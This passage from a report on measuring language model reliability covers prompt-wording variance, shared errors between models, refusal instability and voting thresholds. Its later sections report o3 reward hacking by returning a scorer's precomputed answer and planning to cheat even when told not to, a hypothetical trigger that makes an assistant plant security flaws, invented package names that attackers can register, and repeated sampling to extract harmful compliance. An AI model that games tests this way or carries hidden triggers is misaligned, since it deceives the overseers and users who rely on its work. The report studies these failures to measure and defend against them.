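A researcher can also ask the model to approach a problem differently, for example by working backwards from the conclusion. If the same error appears with several methods, it may come from something they share, such as a misreading of the question. If the error disappears, it may have depended on the original method. But a method poorly suited to the problem can cause new errors.

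Nitarach hoped that giving the eight voters different methods would make their errors less alike and improve the vote. The alternatives to the original instruction were to try small cases first, to work backwards, and to classify the problem before solving it.

| Instructions for the eight voters | Problems solved out of 50 |
|---|---|
| All original (average of 21 runs) | 39.3 |
| Five original, one of each alternative | 40 |
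| Three original, five alternatives | 40 |
| Two of each | 38 |
| All "small cases first" | 37 |
| All "work backwards" | 39 |
| All "classify first" | 36 |

Nitarach found no reliable gain and gave two explanations. The first, that a high temperature had already removed the correlation between attempts, is unsupported because it relies on the formula that gives a negative correlation for any mix of right and wrong attempts. The second is that the alternative methods were less accurate, and this outweighed the benefit of variety. This is more plausible, since each of the three alternatives scored below the original when all eight voters used the same method.

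However, each row except the first reports a single run. With a standard deviation of 1.7, the experiment could have missed a gain or loss of one or two problems. The totals also don't show which errors changed, because two instructions can each fail on 11 problems without failing on the same 11.

### Separating questions, prompts and their interaction

Average accuracy can stay about the same even when many individual answers change. In a larger set of tests by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B changed 15 of its 90 answers when it was shown the other statements about a contract. Eight became right and seven became wrong, so the number of right answers rose by one.

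To measure such changes, a researcher needs several wordings of every question and several samples for each wording. The variance of a single right-or-wrong result then has four parts:

total = question + wording + interaction + sampling

The question part measures how much difficulty varies between questions. The wording part measures whether some wordings make the whole test easier. The interaction measures whether a wording helps on some questions and hurts on others. The sampling part is the variation that remains when the question and wording stay the same. An error that appears only under some wordings mostly adds to the interaction.

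Suppose someone rewrites the five invented questions and draws ten more samples for each:

| Question | Right under the original wording | Right under the new wording | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Q2 | 9 | 6 | −0.3 |
| Q3 | 4 | 2 | −0.2 |
| Q4 | 3 | 8 | +0.5 |
| Q5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Accuracy is 0.52 under both wordings, so the wording part is zero. But with the new wording, the model usually gets Q4 right and still always gets Q5 wrong.

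The other parts take three short calculations:

- **Sampling:** Adding up 10 × *p*(1 − *p*) over the ten combinations of question and wording gives 11. Dividing by 90 (the 100 samples minus the ten combinations) gives 0.122.
- **Question:** The covariance between the two columns of success rates is 0.127.
- **Interaction:** The changes in the last column have a variance of 0.095. Sampling noise accounts for 2 × 0.122/10, or 0.024. Half of the remainder is 0.035. (It is half because each change involves two wordings.)

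Questions therefore account for 45% of the total, sampling for 43% and the interaction for 12%. With only one sample per wording, the researcher could not have separated sampling from the interaction and might have attributed their combined 55% to wording. Romanou and colleagues used one run per version, so they describe their estimates of prompt effects as upper bounds. Those estimates reach about half of the variance in some models.

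In *Measured or Real?*, a study of how reliable measurements of trained models are, Li and Ni (2026) removed the effect of sampling by scoring the option letter to which the model gave the highest probability. They tested 15 open models with up to 7 billion parameters on 2,365 science questions. Each question had 32 versions, combining four wordings, four option orders, and zero or two worked examples.

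For every model, no more than 65% of the variation between questions in one version reflected stable differences in difficulty (a reliability of 0.65). Average accuracy can stay nearly constant even when some errors move to different questions. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy averaged 96.2% and varied by only 1.1 points across the versions, but its reliability was 0.65, so a question it gets wrong in one version has roughly a two in three chance of being wrong in another.

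The feature that mattered most differed between models. The number of examples explained 73% of the variance in Qwen2.5-0.5B's accuracy across versions, while wording explained 71% for the older Qwen2-0.5B. Features can also interact. Adding two examples lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy by 10 to 12 points under three of the wordings and by 51 under the fourth. When Li and Ni presented the same examples as earlier turns in a chat, its accuracy with two examples rose from 0.67 to 0.89. Someone who tested only the fourth wording might have concluded that the model lacked the scientific knowledge.

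Li and Ni recommend averaging over wordings and option orders unless the result is reported for a particular wording or order, but reporting results separately with and without examples. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) similarly advises treating each reasoning mode as a separate condition, because switching modes may change what the test measures.

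Messing also shows how each part affects the average score. With *N* questions, *V* wordings and *R* samples for each combination, the variance of the average is

question/*N* + wording/*V* + interaction/(*NV*) + sampling/(*NVR*)

Adding questions does not reduce the second term. If wordings typically shift accuracy by two points, a test with one wording estimates accuracy over all wordings with a standard error of at least two points, however many questions it includes.

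Messing's own data show much less sensitivity to wording. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. All the prompt terms together made up 2.7% of the variance of the average score, compared with about 80% for the questions. The prompt terms' share is lower because the formula divides the interaction by the number of wordings, but even four times 2.7% would be far less than the questions' share. Li and Ni tested small models and changed the order of the answer options and the examples as well as the wording, which could explain much of the difference.

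The shares also depend on what the researcher measures. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 36% of the variance in originality to the prompt, but only 4% of the variance in how many ideas a model produces.

Answers can change between runs even when the measured repeat effect is small. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributes only about 1% of the variance to repeat effects, which in its analysis are shifts in the average result of a whole run. Changes in individual answers that cancel out would instead count towards the quarter of the variance that is unexplained.

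### Comparing the error with another model's

If a second model makes the same error, the two errors may share a cause, such as a common misconception in the models' training data, a misleading question or a mistake in the answer key. If it doesn't, the error may be specific to the first model, or the second model may have learned more.

Published figures for this overlap seem to conflict. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen made self-consistent errors. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

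The two figures count different things. The 9.6% is a share of all Qwen's questions, including those Llama got right, and it counts a match only if Llama repeated the same error in every sample. The 87% covers only wrong answers, one per model. Suppose Llama was wrong on 40% of Qwen's questions, repeated one wrong answer in every sample on 30% of those, and matched Qwen's answer in 80% of those cases. The overlap would be 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 9.6%, even though the models agreed 80% of the time when both repeated an error.

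Ding's comparison of GPT-4.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows the same effect in real data. Both models were wrong on 14 of 46 GPQA questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them. Those ten questions are 71% of the shared failures but 22% of all the questions.

The tasks also differed. Tan and colleagues used questions with free-text answers, which can be wrong in many different ways. The 305 legal questions had four options each, so two models guessing at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time. The 87% also depends on how agreement was counted. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, any question that only one model failed scores 100%, and two guessing models would average 67%.

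Some of the legal questions were also faulty or impossible to answer. Of the five that all 15 models missed, one depended on a document the models never saw, one was ambiguous and one concerned a contested doctrine. In such cases, the models may agree on a wrong option mainly because of problems with the question.

Larger comparisons also find that models often share errors on multiple-choice tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second, while random choices would match 33% and 13% of the time. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies. But agreement varies widely between questions. *LLMs and the Madness of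 Crowds* (2024) examines 160 questions that all 37 models missed, and finds that the share of models choosing the most popular wrong option ranges from about 23% to 100%.

### Using a second model to detect the error

A second model can help detect an error even if it never answers the question. Tan and colleagues showed this by adding a probe on another model's activations. They took a weighted average of the two probes' scores and chose the weight on separate validation data.

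For self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, the probe on the model's own activations had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a second model gave these results:

| Second model | Its probe alone | Both probes combined |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.869 | 0.869 |

With the two large models, the second probe did almost as well alone as in combination, so most of the improvement probably came from the large models' greater knowledge. The small models provide better evidence about whether errors differ between models. Their probes were slightly worse than Qwen2.5-7B's own, but combining either of them with Qwen2.5-7B's probe worked better than using either probe alone, as one would expect if the probes missed partly different errors. The gain was larger with the small Llama model than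 with the small Qwen model, which belongs to the same family as the model under test.

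## Sorting undesirable behaviour into rare slips and stable tendencies

Developers also want to know how often a model does something it shouldn't, such as helping with a harmful request, recommending software that doesn't exist or cheating on a test. Researchers usually report such behaviour as an average over many prompts. As in the earlier example of two models with the same 1% rate, the average can be the same whether a model slips occasionally on every prompt or almost always on a few. Researchers need to measure a separate rate for each prompt to distinguish these cases.

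### Estimating a rate for each prompt

The researcher first needs a definition of the behaviour precise enough that different people would label the same answer the same way. Small choices in the definition can change the measured rate a lot. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measured how often eight models recommended Python packages that don't exist. The rate was 24.7% of all recommended packages, but counting modules that come with Python as invented would have raised it to 32.3%.

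The next step is to sample each prompt many times at fixed settings and record the share of samples that show the behaviour. This share estimates what *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) calls the prompt's elicitation probability. A histogram of the shares shows whether they cluster near zero, near one or in between. Some of the spread is sampling noise. If every prompt had a true rate of 10% and was sampled ten times, about 35% of prompts would show the behaviour in none of their samples and about 7% would show it in three or more.

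The researcher can then sort the prompts by the 95% confidence interval for each rate. The behaviour is rare on a prompt if the whole interval lies below one half, dominant if it lies above one half, and contested if it includes one half. With 20 samples, up to five cases count as rare and 15 or more as dominant. ("Rare" is generous here, since it includes rates of about a quarter, but a large enough vote would remove those too.)

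Suppose the five invented questions were harmful requests, and a wrong answer meant that the model complied:

| Prompt | Samples that comply | 95% interval for the rate | Compliance is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% | Rare |
| Q2 | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% | Rare |
| Q3 | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | Contested |
| Q4 | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% | Contested |
| Q5 | 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% | Dominant |

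The average compliance rate is 48%. If the observed shares are the true rates, voting over many samples on whether to comply raises it to 60%, because the model then complies every time on Q3, Q4 and Q5. The vote now goes wrong on Q3 because it counts all six compliant samples together, however much their texts differ.

### Refusals that change between samples

Larsen's study of refusals (2025, revised October 2026) collected 20 responses to each of 876 harmful prompts from each of four models (7 to 12 billion parameters), which is enough for this kind of sorting. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The 20 labels were not all the same on 18% of prompts for Gemma 3 12B and on 26% to 28% for the other three models. When labels differed, usually only a few did, and only 7% to 12% of prompts had fewer than 16 matching labels.

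The unstable prompts were concentrated in certain subjects, which Larsen identified by keyword. Larsen does not name the model for this breakdown, but it appears to be Llama 3.1 8B:

| Subject | Prompts | Average share of the most common label | Prompts on which fewer than 16 of 20 labels agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 112 | 57% | 89% |
| Misinformation | 30 | 82% | 20% |
| Hacking | 118 | 86% | 22% |
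| Self-harm | 15 | 99% | 0% |

Larsen suggests that safety training gives clear guidance about self-harm but not about whether reproducing copyrighted text is harmful. Some prompts are probably counted under more than one subject, because the copyright, misinformation and hacking rows imply about 132 unstable prompts, more than the 125 that Larsen reports for Llama in total.

Llama fully complied in 5.9% of all its responses, but in 45.9% of its responses to copyright requests. If both figures come from the same set of responses, copyright requests produced nearly all of the full compliance. A reader who saw only the 5.9% might think the model occasionally helps with anything, including weapons.

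Across the four models, 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and prompt had at least one fully compliant response. Larsen calculated how many times, on average, an attacker would have to send each of these prompts before the model complied. The median was two, so in about half of these combinations the model complied roughly half the time or more, and a vote would keep much of that compliance. In 31% of them, the attacker would need more than five tries, which means that fewer than a fifth of the responses complied, and a vote would remove most of that compliance.

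The result of a vote also depends on how it treats partial compliance, as three of Larsen's examples show:

| Request for | Refused | Partly complied | Complied | Vote if partial counts as compliance | Vote if partial counts as refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyrighted content | 2 | 11 | 7 | Comply, 18 to 2 | Refuse, 13 to 7 |
| Harmful instructions | 3 | 9 | 8 | Comply, 17 to 3 | Refuse, 12 to 8 |
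| A copyrighted passage | 10 | 7 | 3 | Tie, 10 to 10 | Refuse, 17 to 3 |

These 20 samples come from four temperatures, but at any temperature, anyone using a vote as a safeguard has to decide in advance whether a hedged answer to a harmful request is acceptable.

Some studies sample each prompt many times but publish only averages. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, took 100 samples per prompt at each of several temperatures. The failure rate was 5.5% at temperature zero, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. Broadwater's *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) identifies the model as Gemma 3N E4B and counts both gibberish and harmful answers as failures. Broadwater interprets the failures at temperature zero as non-deterministic behaviour. This doesn't follow from the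 average, because a model that always failed on 5.5% of prompts and never on the rest would have the same rate.

### Changes that come from the judge

A judge model can give different labels to identical answers. At temperature zero, Qwen2.5 7B produced the same text in all five runs on 154 of Larsen's prompts, but the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave mixed labels on nine of them (5.8%). For Llama, this happened on only one prompt out of 643.

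Those nine cases are among the 81 prompts on which Qwen's label changed at temperature zero. The judge probably caused more than nine of the 81 changes, because this check covers only prompts with identical texts. If the judge were equally inconsistent on all 876 prompts, it would produce about 51 changes by itself.

The choice of judge also affects the results. Larsen had two judges, Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B, label the same 35,005 responses from Llama and Qwen2.5, and they agreed on 89%. Haiku labelled 8.3% of the responses as full compliance, and Llama 3.1 70B labelled 5.6% that way. When Larsen kept only the responses on which the judges agreed, the share of prompts with changing labels fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen points out that excluding disputed responses also removes behaviour that really is borderline, so the drop doesn't measure judge noise. Having the judge label some of the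 same texts several times would be a more direct check. Haiku ran at its default temperature of 1.0, and a lower setting would probably have made its labels more consistent.

Larsen recommends at least three samples per prompt, because the majority response among three samples matched the majority among all 20 on 95% of prompts. Three samples are often enough to find a model's usual response but not to rule out occasional compliance, since a behaviour that occurs 10% of the time will be absent from all three 73% of the time.

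### Invented packages that keep returning

Programs written by language models sometimes try to load packages that don't exist. An attacker can publish malware under one of those names, so a name that a model produces reliably is more useful to the attacker than one it produces once.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2024) tested whether models repeat the package names they invent. It took 500 prompts that had produced an invented Python package and ran each one ten more times, using models that are now old, such as GPT-4 Turbo and CodeLlama 7B. The same name came back in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and never came back for 39%. It came back more than once for 58%, so about 15% repeated the name two to nine times and 3% repeated it exactly once. Most of these errors were therefore either slips or stable tendencies.

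The researchers started from prompts that had already produced an invented name, so the percentages describe the invented names that users are likely to see rather than all the names a model could invent. A name with a 1% chance of appearing is a hundred times less likely to get into such a sample than one that always appears.

Whole programs would rarely match in a vote, but a system could generate several programs and reject any package that appears in fewer than half of them. This would remove most of the package names that never recurred and keep the 43% that recurred every time.

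Making the sampling less random does not remove the stable names either. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, always choosing the most likely token lowered the package hallucination rate for Python only from 24.7% to 19.3%. When Spracklen and colleagues discarded unlikely tokens, the hallucination rate rose slightly.

For Rust, another programming language, the only evidence is average rates. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) found that temperature had no significant effect on how often models invented Rust packages. For the largest Qwen2.5-Coder model, the rate stayed between 20.65% and 21.10% from temperature 0 to 5. This doesn't show that the same names recurred, because the model could have invented different ones. The result is also surprising, because at the highest temperatures the open models that Spracklen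 and colleagues tested invented more packages than they got right. Whether the temperature setting took effect is worth checking.

Newer models invent packages less often than most of the 2024 models did. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) ran Spracklen and colleagues' prompts on five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A November revision replaced all the figures in the original May version after a check against the live package registries. Invented names made up 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions, compared with averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones in 2024.

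Churilov drew one sample per prompt, so the data can't show how often a name returns when a user repeats a request. But some names do recur across prompts and models. All five models invented the same 104 names, which made up under 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names but 42% of all invented mentions. Asking a second model to write the same program would therefore be a weak safeguard against many of the most common invented names.

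Asking the model whether a given package is real can work better. When Spracklen and colleagues did this, three of the four models recognised their own inventions with more than 75% accuracy. Looking the name up in the registry is more reliable still, unless someone has already registered it. Within about six months, 25 of the names Churilov collected had been registered, and at least one of the new packages contained malware.

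### Cheating on tests, task by task

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring system without doing the task as intended. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes many cases involving OpenAI's o3. In one, the scoring program had already computed the correct answer, and o3 found it and returned it as its own work.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, also published counts for individual tasks. Over 128 runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, o3 cheated in 30.4%:

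| Task | Runs with cheating | Rate | Chance that at least five of nine runs cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up a model-training script | 21 of 21 | 100% | 100% |
| Build a system to solve programming-contest problems in Rust | 12 of 28 | 43% | 33% |
| Speed up a low-level calculation | 6 of 24 | 25% | 5% |
| Other tasks | None found in 55 | – | – |

The values in the last column are calculated as if the observed rates were the true ones. Only the third task had a rate close to the 30.4% average, and a majority rule would affect the three tasks very differently.

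On HCAST, a larger set of mostly software tasks, the average was 0.7%, but all eight cases came from two groups of tasks, with six in 18 runs of one group and two in six runs of the other. METR found none in the other 1,063 runs. The average therefore makes the behaviour look like a rare slip, even though it occurred in a third of the runs on those two groups.

METR may have missed some cases. On the other RE-Bench tasks, it read only runs with unusually high scores, and failed attempts at cheating don't produce high scores. In a comparison on runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this method and an automated monitor together found five cases, but both found only two of them.

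METR also varied the instructions for the training-script task, ran each version 20 times and checked whether o3 planned to cheat in its first response. It did in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% when told not to cheat, 70% when told not to reward hack and 95% when told to use only methods the designer probably intended. With so few runs, these differences could easily be due to chance, but o3 planned to cheat in most runs under every wording.

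Features of the task can matter more. *EvilGenie* (2025) found much higher rates of reward hacking on ambiguous programming problems, including some whose tests arbitrarily accept only one of several valid answers, so that an honest solution often fails.

For many other models, only totals are available. The blog post *Reward hacking* reports ten attempts by each of about 80 open models at each of 250 programming puzzles. Phi-4 cheated five times and its variant Phi-4-reasoning-plus 114 times. Those 114 cases could be one attempt on each of 114 puzzles or nearly every attempt on a dozen. Ten attempts per puzzle would be enough to distinguish these two patterns, but the published rankings give only each model's total.

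### Behaviour that depends on a trigger

A model may show an undesirable behaviour almost every time a prompt has a particular feature and never otherwise, which looks like noise when results are pooled across prompts. For example, a coding assistant might add a security flaw to every program it writes for one company, whose name appears in 0.5% of prompts. A test with one sample for each of 1,000 prompts would find about five flawed programs, which a developer might dismiss as random mistakes.

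Resampling each of those five prompts ten times would reveal the difference with only 50 more samples. If the assistant had a 0.5% chance of adding a flaw on every prompt, ten more samples of one prompt would contain another flaw only about 5% of the time. If the trigger caused the flaws, all ten samples would be flawed. The researcher can then look for what the five prompts have in common and change one feature at a time. Taking the 50 samples from new prompts instead would mostly confirm the 0.5% average.

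This works only if the trigger appears in the test. If the trigger occurs in one prompt in 10,000, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of missing it, however many samples the researcher draws per prompt. Most of the risk from a widely used model can come from such prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* explains that the 99th percentile of the elicitation probabilities suggests how bad the worst of 100 queries will be, while the worst of 10,000 depends on the 99.99th. The paper therefore studies how the highest elicitation probabilities grow with the number of queries.

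Another approach is to search for the rare prompts directly. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that simulating ordinary use can't estimate a behaviour's frequency precisely once it is rare enough. Its method, RARETRAP, generates token sequences from a defined probability distribution, looks for the regions that produce severe behaviour and estimates how much probability they contain. On 12 models, it found prompts that caused severe overuse of computing resources. The probabilities apply to that artificial distribution, so they don't directly predict how often real users would trigger the same behaviour.

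### Where a vote can't be used

To vote on an undesirable behaviour, a system needs a classifier that recognises it in each sample, because ten harmful replies to one request may have no sentence in common. But a system with a reliable classifier may not need a vote. If the classifier can identify the runs that cheated on a task, the system can discard them and keep an honest one, even when most runs cheated. Voting is more useful when the samples provide information, for example when some refusals suggest that a request may be harmful.

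The vote also has to happen before any irreversible action. If an agent deletes a database in its first run, eight careful runs afterwards can't undo it. Running the agent several times on the live system also adds risk. If each run has a 1% chance of a destructive action, nine independent runs have an 8.6% chance of at least one. The agent would have to propose its actions or work in an isolated copy of the system, with the vote choosing among the results. Voting may still fail on long sequences of actions, which may differ in so many details that no two match.

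Rare behaviour still matters wherever users get a single sample, as in ordinary chat. At a 1% rate, a million answers contain about 10,000 cases. A user who wants the behaviour can also keep asking. If a model complies with a harmful request 10% of the time, ten separate attempts have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Taking a vote among several samples in each attempt would make this much harder, but would use several times the compute.

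### Thresholds when mistakes have unequal costs

A majority is a sensible threshold if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. But helping with a dangerous request may be much worse than refusing a harmless one, so a system might answer only if nearly all of its samples comply.

Suppose that out of 1,000 requests, 900 are harmless and 100 harmful. The model complies with each harmless request 95% of the time and with each harmful one 30% of the time. The system draws five samples, and a harmless request refused by mistake costs 1 unit:

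| The system answers if | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered | Total cost if a harmful answer costs 1 | Total cost if it costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample complies (no vote) | 45 | 30 | 75 | 645 |
| At least 3 of 5 comply | 1 | 16 | 17 | 327 |
| At least 4 of 5 comply | 20 | 3 | 23 | 82 |
| All 5 comply | 204 | 0.2 | 204 | 208 |

If answering a harmful request and refusing a harmless one are equally bad, the majority rule is best. If answering a harmful request is 20 times as bad, requiring four of five samples to comply is best. Raising the threshold from three to four affects only requests with exactly three compliant samples, which include on average about 13 harmful requests and 19 harmless ones. If each refused harmless request counts as one unit of harm, refusing them all prevents 265 units and causes 19. Requests with exactly four compliant samples include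 about three harmful and 183 harmless ones, so raising the threshold again would cause more harm than it prevented.

The result depends on how the 30% is spread over the harmful requests. If the model always complied with 30 out of 100 harmful requests and never with the other 70, every threshold would let the same 30 through. A stricter rule would refuse more harmless requests without blocking any more harmful ones. To choose a threshold, the operator needs the rate for each prompt as well as the two averages.

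*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) proves that for a fixed group of voters, the best threshold never falls as the penalty for wrong approvals rises. Li and Hai also tested thresholds on 28 models that accepted or rejected items in four tasks, such as checking whether code was correct. Setting the threshold according to the error penalties reduced the average loss by 13% compared with a majority vote, and accounting for correlated errors as well raised the reduction to 16%.

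Four fifths of the weight in that comparison went to groups containing different models. Resampling one model helped much less, and a majority vote of three samples reduced the average loss by only 0.001. Li and Hai estimated the correlation between samples by assuming a continuous score behind each yes-or-no vote, and the median correlation for samples from the same model was 1.00. When one model's samples agree this often, changing the threshold will rarely change the decision.
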